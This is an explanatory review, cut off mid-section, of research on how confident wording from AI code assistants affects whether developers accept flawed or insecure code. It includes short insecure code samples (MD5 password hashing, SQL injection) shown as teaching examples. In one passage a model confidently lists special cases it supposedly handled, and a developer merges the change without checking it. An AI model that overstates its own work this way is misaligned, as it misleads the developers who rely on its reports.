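# Confidence wording in AI code assistants and developers' overreliance on flawed code

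## Confidence wording, reliance and how both are measured

A code assistant is an AI tool that suggests code or answers programming questions for a person who decides what to use. It usually presents the code with some explanation, and the wording can signal how far the developer can depend on the code. Suppose a developer asks for a function that stores users' passwords, and the assistant returns one that runs each password through MD5, a hash function from the early 1990s, and saves the result. MD5 is so fast that an attacker who steals the database can test billions of guesses a second, which is why current practice favours deliberately slow functions such as bcrypt or Argon2. The assistant could present this code with the words "this is secure" or with "I'm not sure this is current practice". The vulnerability, meaning the flaw that an attacker can exploit, is the same in both cases,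 but the wording may affect whether the developer uses the code.

Researchers have tested whether such wording changes how often people accept wrong answers and whether it improves their decisions. Security researchers have used password storage as an experimental task for programmers, but much of the cleanest evidence on wording comes from people who were not programming.

A confidence marker is a word or phrase that signals how sure the speaker is. A hedge is a marker of doubt, such as "it might be" or "I'm not sure, but". Assertive phrasing signals certainty, with or without a marker. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that readers take a plain statement as a confident one. An assistant that introduces the MD5 function with "Here is the code" is therefore using assertive phrasing. Stated confidence is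 a model's own report, in words or as a number, of how likely its answer is to be right.

Words express probability imprecisely. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and language models express doubt, cites studies in which people used and understood "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also hedge to be polite or to escape blame, so a hedge does not always express doubt.

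### The words, the probability and the code

Apart from any confidence it expresses in words, a language model computes a probability for each token, or small piece of text, that it generates. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GPT-3.5, a model several generations old. Asked to complete a function that clears jobs from a list, the model produced a line with a bug, though the line's average token probability was 91%. Across thousands of line completions, only 52% of those with an average above 90% passed their tests. Token probability measures how expected the text is after what came before it, so a common mistake, such as the use of MD5 in many old tutorials, can have a high probability.

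Researchers can also estimate a model's internal confidence by asking it the same question many times and counting how often the answers conflict. They can then compare that estimate with the model's wording. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) breaks a response into assertions. For example, a response might state flatly that Barack Obama is an American politician and then add, with an "I think", that he was born in 1961. The response is faithful if the decisiveness of each assertion matches the model's confidence in it. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) makes the same distinction between internal and external certainty.

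Researchers often measure decisiveness by having another language model score the text from 0 (hesitant) to 1 (leaving no room for doubt). *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses such a scoring prompt and finds that the same uncertainty marker corresponds to quite different levels of internal confidence on different sets of questions. The best current models typically reach 0.5 to 0.7 on a combined score for how well wording matches confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) interprets this range as weak alignment.

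Whether the code is correct is also a separate question, and the answer depends on how the code is checked. The MD5 function would pass any test that creates an account and logs in. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) counts a program as secure only if it passes its functional tests and no exploit test succeeds against it. This standard still covers only the attacks included in the exploit tests.

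Faithful wording does not by itself protect anyone from flawed code. If a model assigns a high probability to a function that hashes passwords with MD5 and describes it as secure, its wording is faithful, but the passwords are still exposed. A hedge helps only if the model's probability is lower when the code is wrong, the wording shows the difference, and the developer acts on it.

### Overreliance, underreliance and what to count

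Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. All three terms describe behaviour, so a programmer who accepts generated code that contains a vulnerability (an example from Ibrahim and colleagues) has overrelied regardless of what she thinks of the tool.

Judging reliance by its outcome can penalize sensible decisions. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, describes a case from Fok and Weld in which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. An unsure person who follows the AI is acting sensibly, but under the outcome definition this counts as overreliance on the rare occasions when the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld would instead judge whether the person follows the AI when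 it is likely to do better than they would. That is probably a fairer way to judge one developer's conduct. Most experiments still grade outcomes, and there is a good reason to do so for security, since a vulnerability does the same damage however reasonable the decision to accept it was.

Agreement is also not quite the same as reliance. A developer who would have used MD5 anyway isn't swayed when she accepts a suggestion to use it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice. In 20 of them, people answered first, then saw the advice and could revise their answer, which separates agreement from reliance. Code assistants seldom work that way, because the suggestion tends to arrive before the developer has written anything. The studies also provide little direct evidence about developers, since 20 of the 22 tested novices,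 often crowd workers.

A study has to count both kinds of error, as a hypothetical example shows. An assistant makes 100 suggestions, 80 right and 20 flawed.

| Wording and acceptance | Right code accepted | Flawed code accepted | Right code rejected | Flawed share of accepted code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges; the developer accepts 90% of both | 72 | 18 | 8 | 20% |
| Hedges on everything; 70% of both | 56 | 14 | 24 | 20% |
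| Hedges mainly on flawed code; 90% of right, 40% of flawed | 72 | 8 | 8 | 10% |

When the assistant hedges every suggestion, the developer accepts four fewer flawed suggestions but also rejects 16 more correct ones. One in five of the suggestions she accepts is still flawed, and her correct decisions (accepting correct code or rejecting flawed code) fall from 74 to 62. A researcher who reported only overreliance would record this as a success. Her judgment improves only when the hedges are mainly on flawed code, which raises her correct decisions to 84.

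Even if a security flaw does far more harm than a lost suggestion, a blanket cut in acceptance to 70% is never better than both accepting everything and accepting nothing. Let a right suggestion be worth 1 and let a flawed one do harm *c*. A developer who accepts a fraction *a* of everything then gains *a*(80 − 20*c*). If *c* is below 4, the bracket is positive, and any cut in acceptance loses value. If *c* is above 4, it is negative, and she should accept nothing. The hedge may prompt her to review the code and find the flaw, but then she is rejecting flawed code more often than right code, and she has moved towards the bottom row of the table.

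Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported overreliance as a metric and only 8 reported underreliance. Passi and colleagues cite a trial in which first-person hedges reduced overreliance without ending it. Based on the table, the next thing to check is whether the hedges also changed how often participants accepted correct answers.

### Why trust scores and acceptance come apart

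Many studies measure trust, an attitude, usually with a questionnaire. A typical one, in the appendix of *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), asks people to rate six statements on a seven-point scale, including "I trust the AI" and "I can depend on the AI". These ratings cover the tool as a whole, but developers accept or reject one suggestion at a time. A developer with moderate trust in a tool can accept every incorrect suggestion or none of them.

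People also rely on tools for reasons other than trust, such as a deadline or a heavy workload. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because approaching an expert was socially harder. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the field, notes mismatches between questionnaire answers and behaviour in several studies.

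Trust and reliance also differ in finer-grained ratings. In *Why not both?* (2023), people made decisions while seeing a model's predictions and rated both their trust and their reliance. When they switched to the model's answer, trust rose by 5.51% and reliance by 33.11%. People rated their reliance below 3 out of 7 in 29% of the trials where they and the model agreed, so agreement was also a poor sign of reliance.

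The questionnaires also have problems. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and then fill in the most common trust questionnaire, which dates from 2000. The answers fitted two factors, trust and distrust, better than the single factor the questionnaire is supposed to measure.

The level of trust developers report in surveys depends heavily on how the answer options are worded. According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*, 33% of developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code, while 84% used AI tools or planned to. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* reported that 87% had some level of trust, up from a 2025 figure it now gives as 31%. The 87% combines four answers, three of them conditional. The most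 popular, at 48%, was "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". Only 6.6% chose the answer that extended trust to important work decisions. The increase therefore doesn't show that developers now accept more flawed code.

### Calibration, ECE and AUROC

To hedge on flawed code but not on correct code, the model needs a signal that distinguishes the two. Researchers assess stated confidence on two properties that are easy to confuse.

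Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy: of the answers given at 70%, 70% should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

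ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0 means perfect calibration. In an example from Siddiq and colleagues, a model that always reports 100% confidence but is right 20% of the time has an ECE of 0.8.

Discrimination is how well a signal separates right outputs from wrong ones. It is commonly measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains AUROC as the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

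Four invented models can show how the two measures move independently. Each produces 100 suggestions, again with 80 right and 20 flawed.

| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on everything | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 95% on 60 suggestions (48 right), 70% on 40 (32 right) | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| C | 90% on 80 suggestions (72 right), 40% on 20 (8 right) | 0 | 0.75 |
| D | 99% on the 80 right ones, 85% on the 20 flawed ones | 0.18 | 1 |

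For model B the calculation is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. Its accuracy is 80% at both confidence levels, so its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are more likely to be right. For model C, pairing each of the 80 right answers with each of the 20 wrong ones gives 1,600 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 864 pairs, and 672 are ties, which count as half. The result is (864 + 336) ÷ 1,600 = 0.75.

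Model A is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors, because any rule for turning its confidence into words will hedge everything or nothing. With Model C, hedging everything below 50% would mark 12 of the 20 flawed suggestions and 8 of the 80 correct ones. Model D has the worst ECE of the four, since it assigns 85% confidence to code that is always wrong, yet hedging everything below 90% would mark every flawed suggestion and no correct ones. However, someone has to know where to set the threshold, and a developer who takes "85%" at face value will be badly misled.

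Because of cases like model A, many researchers also report the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The score reflects both properties, and lower is better. Model A gets 0.16 and model C gets 0.12. Spiess and colleagues use the score of a model like A, which always states its overall accuracy, as the baseline that a useful confidence signal has to beat.

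Calibration and discrimination also diverge in real systems. Siddiq and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next write 20 programs for each of 100 security-sensitive Python tasks. One of their measures used the share of secure programs on a task as the confidence for all 20. ECE was necessarily near zero, but this confidence value could not distinguish secure programs from exploitable ones written for the same task. Training can also make the two diverge. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on mathematics problems with a reward for accurate confidence. Its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise, because the model had mostly shifted its answers among a few high confidence values.

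## Wrong code that comes with a fluent explanation

Code assistants usually answer a developer's question with code and an explanation, but seldom with a number for how sure the model is. The developer has to decide from the code and explanation whether to use the answer. Researchers have studied how well programmers do this when the answer reads well but is wrong. None of the studies below varied only the confidence wording, so they are better evidence of how often programmers miss errors than of why they miss them.

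### ChatGPT's answers to Stack Overflow questions

On Stack Overflow, programmers answer each other's questions, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT 517 of the site's questions and compared each reply with the accepted human answer. The sample had roughly equal numbers of popular and obscure questions, old and new ones, and conceptual, how-to and debugging ones. In about 216 hours of labelling, two of the researchers checked ChatGPT's answers sentence by sentence against the accepted answer, official documentation and other online sources.

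They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. One wrong statement was enough to make an answer incorrect, so this figure includes answers whose code wasn't broken. The most common problem was missing the point of the question, which happened in 54% of the incorrect answers. For example, one user asked why the file upload area on a web page didn't work. ChatGPT's answer covered file paths and server permissions, while the human answer fixed the page by adding an identifier to the upload field. Errors in the code itself appeared in 28% of the incorrect answers, or about 15% of all answers. Of these code errors, 48% were wrong logic and 39% were wrong uses of libraries or functions, some of which didn't exist. Only 2% were syntax errors, which a computer rejects at once, so most of the wrong code looked like it would work.

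The answers came from the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and the paper first appeared in 2023. That model is now several generations old, so 52% is not an estimate for current assistants. GPT-4 did somewhat better even then, correctly answering 6 of 21 questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong.

GPT-3.5 did worse on newer questions. Its answers were incorrect for 47% of the questions posted before ChatGPT's release and 58% of those posted after it. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar drop for two later models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on Stack Overflow questions about whole code repositories. Their average scores were 14% and 17% lower on questions asked after their training data ended.

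Kabir and colleagues also compared the wording of another 2,000 pairs of ChatGPT and human answers. They used software that counts words in psychological categories, such as tentativeness ("perhaps") and certainty ("always"). ChatGPT's answers had 10% fewer tentative words than the human ones and scored 13% higher on "clout", a category meant to capture confident and influential language. They also had 4% fewer certainty words, but that difference was not significant.

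ChatGPT's answers contained less hedging than the human answers, which more often included phrases like "I guess" and warnings about side effects. Readers tend to take a plain statement as a confident one. The researchers noticed phrases such as "this will certainly fix it" in ChatGPT's answers, but it did not use more certainty words overall.

The word counts cannot show whether ChatGPT's wrong answers sounded as sure as its right ones, because nobody had checked these 2,000 answers for correctness. If the hedges were mainly in the wrong answers, the average would not reveal it.

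### Which answers programmers preferred

For the user study, the same researchers recruited 11 students and one software engineer by word of mouth. Each had 20 minutes to work through up to eight questions. For each question, they rated two unlabeled answers shown in random order, one from ChatGPT and one from a human. ChatGPT's answer was wrong for five of the eight questions. Participants could search the web and run the code, but could not look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT.

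The participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 34.82% of the time, and 77.27% of those preferred answers contained misinformation. They also failed to recognize 39.34% of the incorrect answers. Overall, they rated the human answers as more correct (4.41 against 3.21 out of 5) and more useful.

In such a small sample, the 77% figure is too close to chance to show that wrong answers were especially attractive. ChatGPT was wrong on 62.5% of the questions, so people who ignored correctness would have picked a wrong answer in roughly that share of their choices for ChatGPT. The 12 participants produced 56 pairs of ratings and favoured ChatGPT in about 20. About 15 of those choices were for a wrong answer, compared with the 12 or 13 expected by chance. The result still suggests that correctness had little influence on the choices in ChatGPT's favour, even though 10 of the 12 participants named it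 as a main reason for their preferences.

The 39% miss rate is more useful, but Kabir and colleagues don't report how often participants doubted a correct answer, so it doesn't show how well participants told right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers asked participants who had missed an error what had misled them. Seven of the 12 mentioned logical, insightful explanations and complete, easy-to-read solutions. Six mentioned their own lack of expertise, although there was no statistically significant link between knowing the topic and catching the errors. Two said the answers had convinced them by resembling human ones. Language also affected which answers people preferred. Four participants liked ChatGPT's polite, well-structured style, and one said, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". Two others preferred the casual style of the human answers.

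These reasons concern fluency, completeness and politeness more than certainty. Participants also gave them afterwards, and people often don't know what influenced them. The comparison can't show which feature influenced participants either, because the ChatGPT and human answers differed in length, structure, tone and correctness.

Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, isolated one of these differences. They had 173 programmers attempt a JavaScript exercise, then showed them an AI-generated solution they could use to revise their own. The solution had AI-written comments in one condition and no comments in the other. Programmers who saw the comments submitted code more similar to the AI's solution, whatever their expertise. Text around the code can therefore change how much of it programmers adopt. However, the comments described the code, so the study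 did not test confidence markers, and the researchers measured adoption, not overreliance.

### Judging AI-generated assertions

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, measured how programmers treated both correct and incorrect AI output. An assertion is a line of code that states something that should be true at that point in the program. For a function that prepares passwords for storage, it could look like this:

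```python
stored = hash_password(password)
assert stored != password
```

If the function returns the password unchanged, the second line stops the program with an error. The assertion is correct, because any sound password function will satisfy it, but it is far from complete, because a function that uses MD5 will too.

Some researchers have proposed that developers review AI-written assertions instead of the full code, because assertions are shorter and the computer can check the code against them. This works only if developers can recognize a bad assertion.

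The experiment, published in July 2026, involved 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers. The researchers asked each programmer to judge ten assertions about short functions and to assume that the functions themselves were correct. They used 26 functions, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion. An assertion counted as incorrect if it would raise an error for at least one valid result. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the assertions for an earlier study.

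Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions, but also 51% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 for both kinds of assertion, and it was no higher when they judged correctly than when they judged incorrectly. If half of a set of assertions is incorrect and programmers accept them at these rates, 41% of the assertions they accept will be incorrect, only slightly less than the original half.

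The gap was widest for a function that takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. 92% of participants recognized the correct assertion as correct, and 10% recognized the incorrect one as incorrect. The incorrect assertion fails when the first list contains a repeated element that also appears in the second. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion requires [1, 1]. A programmer has to think of such a list and work through the code by hand to notice this.

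Participants who caught an incorrect assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, while those who accepted one spent 97. In a follow-up study, ten programmers thought aloud as they judged five assertions each. Many compared the assertion with the function's description, clause by clause. This worked well when the assertion left out a requirement, but it helps less when every requirement seems to be there and the logic is subtly wrong. Intuition played a part in 12 of the 50 judgments, including 7 of the 11 wrong ones.

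Kaufman and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the gap between 74% and 49%. Programmers may be inclined to accept what an AI suggests, or finding a flaw may be harder than confirming that something is right. The experiment had no human-written assertions for comparison, so it cannot separate the two. The researchers hadn't planned to study this gap, but noticed it in their early analysis while looking for an effect of explanations.

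### What the explanations added

In the same experiment, most of the assertions came with a comment that described them in plain language. The comments did not help overall, although the researchers had written down in advance that they expected them to. Even when the comment matched the assertion exactly, participants were not significantly more accurate than with no comment, and they spent about 20 seconds longer on the task.

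Incomplete comments did the most harm. For example, one comment on the two-list function mentioned that the result is sorted but omitted that it has no repeats. Accuracy was 54% with incomplete comments, significantly lower than with exact comments. It was 63% with no comment, but the researchers describe that comparison as anecdotal. Confidence was significantly higher with incomplete comments than with none, at 4.25 against 3.99.

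Incomplete comments made programmers more confident but no more accurate. The examples in the paper simply describe what the assertion checks, without words like "clearly" or "definitely". Removing such words from an assistant's explanations might therefore not be enough to prevent overconfidence.

The assertions came from old models, but that matters less here than for ChatGPT's error rate on Stack Overflow questions. The experiment tested people on a fixed set of errors, and there is no obvious reason for people to have become much better at spotting them. Newer models may make errors that are harder or easier to see. They also make fewer errors, whereas the researchers chose to use equal numbers of correct and incorrect assertions. The participants judged one short function at a time, which is easier than reviewing a change that affects several files.

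The researchers also found no evidence that programming experience, Python expertise, practice at writing assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy.

### Longer explanations and trust in code review

Another experiment, *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, October 2026), tested explanations in code review, where a developer checks a proposed change before it becomes part of a project. The researchers recruited 34 people online in May 2025, all of whom knew Python. About half worked as developers, and the rest included students. Each participant reviewed nine real changes to an open-source collection of algorithms, with a recommendation from GPT-4o to accept or reject each change.

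The participants saw three versions of the tool, with three changes in each. The first gave only a recommendation. The second added review comments explaining the recommendation, about 320 words per change. The third also highlighted parts of the code, and participants could hover over these to read further explanations, about 470 words in all. After each version, they filled in a trust questionnaire.

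| What the participant saw | Trust (out of 5) | Agreement with the AI | Average time per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% | 164 seconds |
| Recommendation and review comments | 3.77 | 89% | 148 seconds |
| Recommendation, comments and explanations in the code | 3.99 | 77% | 166 seconds |

Trust rose with the amount of explanation, but after correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference was between the fullest version and the bare recommendation. Agreement differed significantly only between the review comments and the bare recommendation. The differences in time were not significant.

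The higher trust scores are not evidence of better decisions. All nine recommendations matched what the project had decided, so a tool that persuaded people to accept everything would have got a perfect score. Adding review comments cut the share of correct recommendations that people rejected from 33% to 11%, which is a real reduction in underreliance. The experiment could not measure overreliance, because it included no wrong recommendations.

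Ratings of the trust questionnaire's statement "I can count on it to be correct all the time" changed significantly between the three versions. All three gave the same recommendations, so accuracy cannot explain the change. People thought the tool was more reliable because its explanations were longer.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the fullest explanations may have made people more critical. Agreement with the AI was 77% with these explanations and 89% with the review comments alone, although the difference was not significant after correction. All the written answers that expressed doubt or disagreement about the AI's reasoning came from the version with the fullest explanations. One participant, for example, found the argument plausible but overruled the AI because it seemed to contradict the recommendation. Such scrutiny would be valuable if a recommendation were wrong, but the recommendations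 in this experiment were correct, so it could only make people's decisions worse. The researchers propose a follow-up with deliberately flawed recommendations, which is needed to find out whether explanations help people catch bad advice.

A programming mistake also meant that the shuffling did not give every pairing of changes and versions an equal chance. Some of the differences in the table could therefore come from which changes people saw with each version.

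### How closely developers say they read

People in these experiments knew they had to judge an answer, whereas developers at work decide for themselves how closely to look. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) asked 116 users of AI coding tools in Bangladesh about this, most of them software engineers. The title refers to "vibe coding", in which a programmer describes what she wants and an AI writes the code. Almost all respondents used ChatGPT, and about three quarters used Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which work inside the code editor, so the results cover a mix of tools and models.

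25% of respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Another 44.8% read the code but expect to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% skim it or run it straight away. All but one had accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug.

Running the code and looking at the output was a more common check (73.3%) than tracing its logic mentally (66.4%) or writing unit tests (26.7%). *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) found a similar preference among scientists who program, most of them at American universities. The paper draws on 506 accounts from 2025, each describing one task and how the scientist had checked the AI's work. The scientists ran the code in 52.8% of the accounts, read it in 19.4%, and used automated tests in about 3%. Their confidence in their own checking was not reliably related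 to which checks they described. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves.

Many security flaws, such as the use of MD5 for passwords, are hard to find by running the code. Someone has to read the code or test it for the specific weakness.

### Careful reading, experience and confident answers

Latif and colleagues also asked survey respondents whether they inspect an answer less closely when the AI presents it confidently. About a third reported this and similar habits. The researchers then correlated the answers with how carefully people said they read code, using Spearman's ρ, which compares how respondents rank on two questions and runs from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no consistent relation) to 1 (the same order).

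People who said they read more carefully were much less likely to say that a confident presentation made them inspect less (ρ = −.62). They also reported fewer cases of accepting code that later proved buggy (ρ = −.53).

The correlation between years of programming experience and accepting confident answers was much weaker (ρ = −.26). Experienced programmers were also somewhat more likely to read carefully, with a jump after seven years of experience. In every group with up to seven years, between 9.7% and 12.9% said they read every line, compared with 50% of those with 8 to 15 years and 53.3% of those with more. The last two groups had only 41 members combined, so the size of the jump is uncertain.

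None of this shows that a confident tone causes developers to accept code. The most basic problem is that the survey asked respondents how they react to confident answers but didn't test whether they behave differently when the same answer is hedged.

The two questions behind the −.62 correlation also overlap in meaning. Someone who reads every line thoroughly can hardly say she inspects some answers less closely, so much of the correlation may come from asking about the same habit twice.

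Both answers also come from the same person. Someone who is conscientious, or wants to appear so, will tend to claim careful reading and deny being swayed by confidence, which would produce a negative correlation even if tone had no effect on anyone. Latif and colleagues raise the point about conscientiousness themselves and make no causal claim. Because they questioned each person only once, they also cannot tell whether careful reading protected people from confident wrong answers or a bad experience with one taught them to read carefully. The weaker correlation with experience has other possible explanations too, since developers with more than eight years of experience may have different jobs and more responsibility for what goes wrong.

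The paper's most direct evidence about tone is a comment from one respondent, who wrote that "the confident tone did the reviewing for me". The model had confidently explained its approach and neatly listed the special cases it supposedly handled, much like the reports that coding agents write about their own work. The respondent skimmed the change and merged it.

That account of overreliance is believable, but it is one person's memory of one case, and the summary was detailed as well as confident. Developers also accept code for reasons unrelated to how confident the explanation sounds. Another participant, whom the researchers watched at work, accepted code he had doubts about because he had already paid for the tokens and planned to fix any bugs later. To find out how much tone contributes, researchers have to give people the same answer in confident and hesitant wording and compare what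 they do.

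## Whether developers with an AI assistant write less secure code and feel surer of it

Several research teams have given some programmers a code assistant and others none, then searched both groups' code for vulnerabilities. Some teams also asked the programmers how secure they thought their code was. None of the teams varied how the assistant worded its answers, so the experiments can show whether developers with an assistant are too sure of their code, but not whether confident wording is the reason.

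### Five security tasks with and without Codex

The best-known of these experiments, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023), comes mainly from Stanford University. Its 47 participants had up to two hours in total for five short security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Two thirds were undergraduates, and 15% wrote code professionally. Of the 47, 33 were randomly assigned an AI assistant and the rest worked without one. Everyone could search the web.

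The assistant ran on codex-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's early code model Codex. It continued whatever text or code the participant typed rather than holding a conversation, and the participant could copy the output into their own solution.

In one task, participants had to write a JavaScript function that adds a student's name and age to a database table. Codex often solved it by joining pieces of text into a command, roughly like this:

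```javascript
db.run("INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES ('" + name + "', " + age + ")");
```

The quotation marks are all that separates the name from the command around it. If someone enters a name that itself contains a quotation mark, the name ends early and the database treats the rest as part of the command. An attacker can use this to read or change data, which is known as SQL injection. The safe version has placeholders in the command and supplies the values separately:

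```javascript
db.run("INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES (?, ?)", [name, age]);
```

Both versions add an ordinary student correctly, so a quick test doesn't reveal the difference.

Answers to the other tasks had their own typical flaws. For encryption, some participants used trivial ciphers, such as replacing each letter with another. For opening files from one permitted directory, Codex's code often checked only that the file path began with that directory's name, although such a path can still lead elsewhere. The table shows the shares of secure and insecure answers; the rest had lesser flaws or were impossible to judge.

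| Task | Secure, with AI | Secure, without AI | Insecure, with AI | Insecure, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% | 52% | 14% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Open files from one directory (Python) | 12% | 29% | 73% | 50% |
| Add a student to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | 36% | 21% |
| Format a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% | 33% | 43% |

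People with the assistant gave secure answers less often than people without it on every task except the one in C. On the signing task, the usual mistake was a poor source of randomness, which came from the library Codex chose. Such libraries often have a warning in their documentation that they are insecure. One participant who received such code added a missing import, wrote tests to check that it worked, and submitted it once the tests passed.

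These percentages come from very few people, and each person without the assistant counts for about seven percentage points. On the signing task, one of the 33 people with the assistant gave a secure answer (3%), compared with three of the 14 without it (21%). Perry and colleagues report this difference as significant (p = 0.039), but they used a chi-squared test, which is unreliable for such small counts. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives a p-value of about 0.07.

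The paper reports the database result inconsistently. The share of vulnerable answers without AI is 7% (one person) in the text but 21% (three people) in the table. The reported p-value of 0.041 matches one person. With three, it would be about 0.32, which is far from significant.

Perry and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a regression that controlled for security courses, student status and years of programming. The odds of a secure answer were about half as high with the assistant, but this difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). Among the individual tasks, encryption had the lowest p-value (0.018), which was still above the 0.01 threshold the researchers set to correct for multiple comparisons. They nonetheless describe code written with the assistant as "significantly less secure" in the abstract. The results make it plausible that this assistant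 harms security, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### How sure the participants were

After each task, participants rated how secure they thought their answer was. People with the assistant gave higher ratings on average on all five tasks, even though their code was less often secure on the four Python and JavaScript tasks.

Among people who wrote insecure encryption code, those with the assistant rated their belief that it was secure at 3.5 on average, compared with 2.0 for those without it. However, the 2.0 is an average of only two people's ratings.

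Participants who trusted the assistant more tended to write less secure code. On the directory task, people with secure answers rated their trust in the AI to write secure code at 1.5, and people with insecure answers rated it at 4.0. The other tasks showed a difference in the same direction, but the groups were again tiny, and the signing task's average for secure answers comes from one person. Trust may have led people to check the code less. Alternatively, people who already knew about security may have trusted Codex less and written better code because of that knowledge. On the database task, participants with security experience copied 7% of Codex's outputs, and those without it copied 25%. The signing and directory tasks showed almost no such difference.

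Participants' comments suggest some reasons they trusted Codex. One, who described being weak at JavaScript, said, "I trusted the machine to know more than I did". Another trusted it because "it used library functions". Codex mostly returned code, with few of the reassuring sentences that a chat assistant adds, so people can apparently become overconfident without such reassurance.

The security of people's answers was also related to how they prompted Codex. They wrote an average of 4.6 prompts per task, but only 1% of all prompts mentioned security or safety. Many reused Codex's previous output as their next prompt. This was common among prompts whose output people accepted, but much less common among those that led to secure answers. Most of the secure answers (87%) differed substantially from anything Codex had produced.

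Participants could also raise the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more varied. On the encryption task, 20% of those who adjusted it gave insecure answers, compared with 70% of those who did not. Perry and colleagues point out that people comfortable with such settings may simply be better programmers.

### Three experiments that found little or no harm

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) gave computer science students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C. The list's items link to each other through memory addresses, and mistakes with these can create serious vulnerabilities. Only some students received suggestions from code-cushman-001, a less powerful Codex model. Of the 105 students who signed up, 58 produced code that the researchers could analyse.

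The students with suggestions produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the students without them, so a small increase is still possible. In the assisted group, 63% of the bugs came from code the students wrote themselves and 36% from suggestions they accepted. These shares don't show which source was riskier, since that also depends on how much of the code came from suggestions.

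The second C experiment used GitHub Copilot, a commercial assistant also built on Codex. Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, had 25 people, most of them graduate students, solve one problem with Copilot and another without. One problem was to write a sign-in function, and the other, which proved harder, was to write a function that carries out the transactions listed in a file. The researchers told everyone, aloud and in writing, to write secure code.

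Two people checked each program by hand for 11 or 12 types of weakness. Scores ran from 0 if all were present to 100 if none were. Solutions written with Copilot were more secure on the harder problem, but Copilot made no difference on the easier one. Among the 17 people with valid solutions to both, the average score was 65.2 with Copilot and 66.3 without. Eight of them scored higher with Copilot and nine without.

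The evidence for a benefit on the harder problem is weak. Each participant solved each problem only once, so the comparison is between different people. Only 18 of them submitted a valid solution, and most of the participants had never used Copilot before.

The largest and most recent of the four experiments tested Google's Gemini. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) recruited 159 developers through the freelance platform Upwork. A third used the free version of Gemini, a third the paid version, and a third no AI. All extended a small Python web application in which users register, log in and manage a list of websites. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security.

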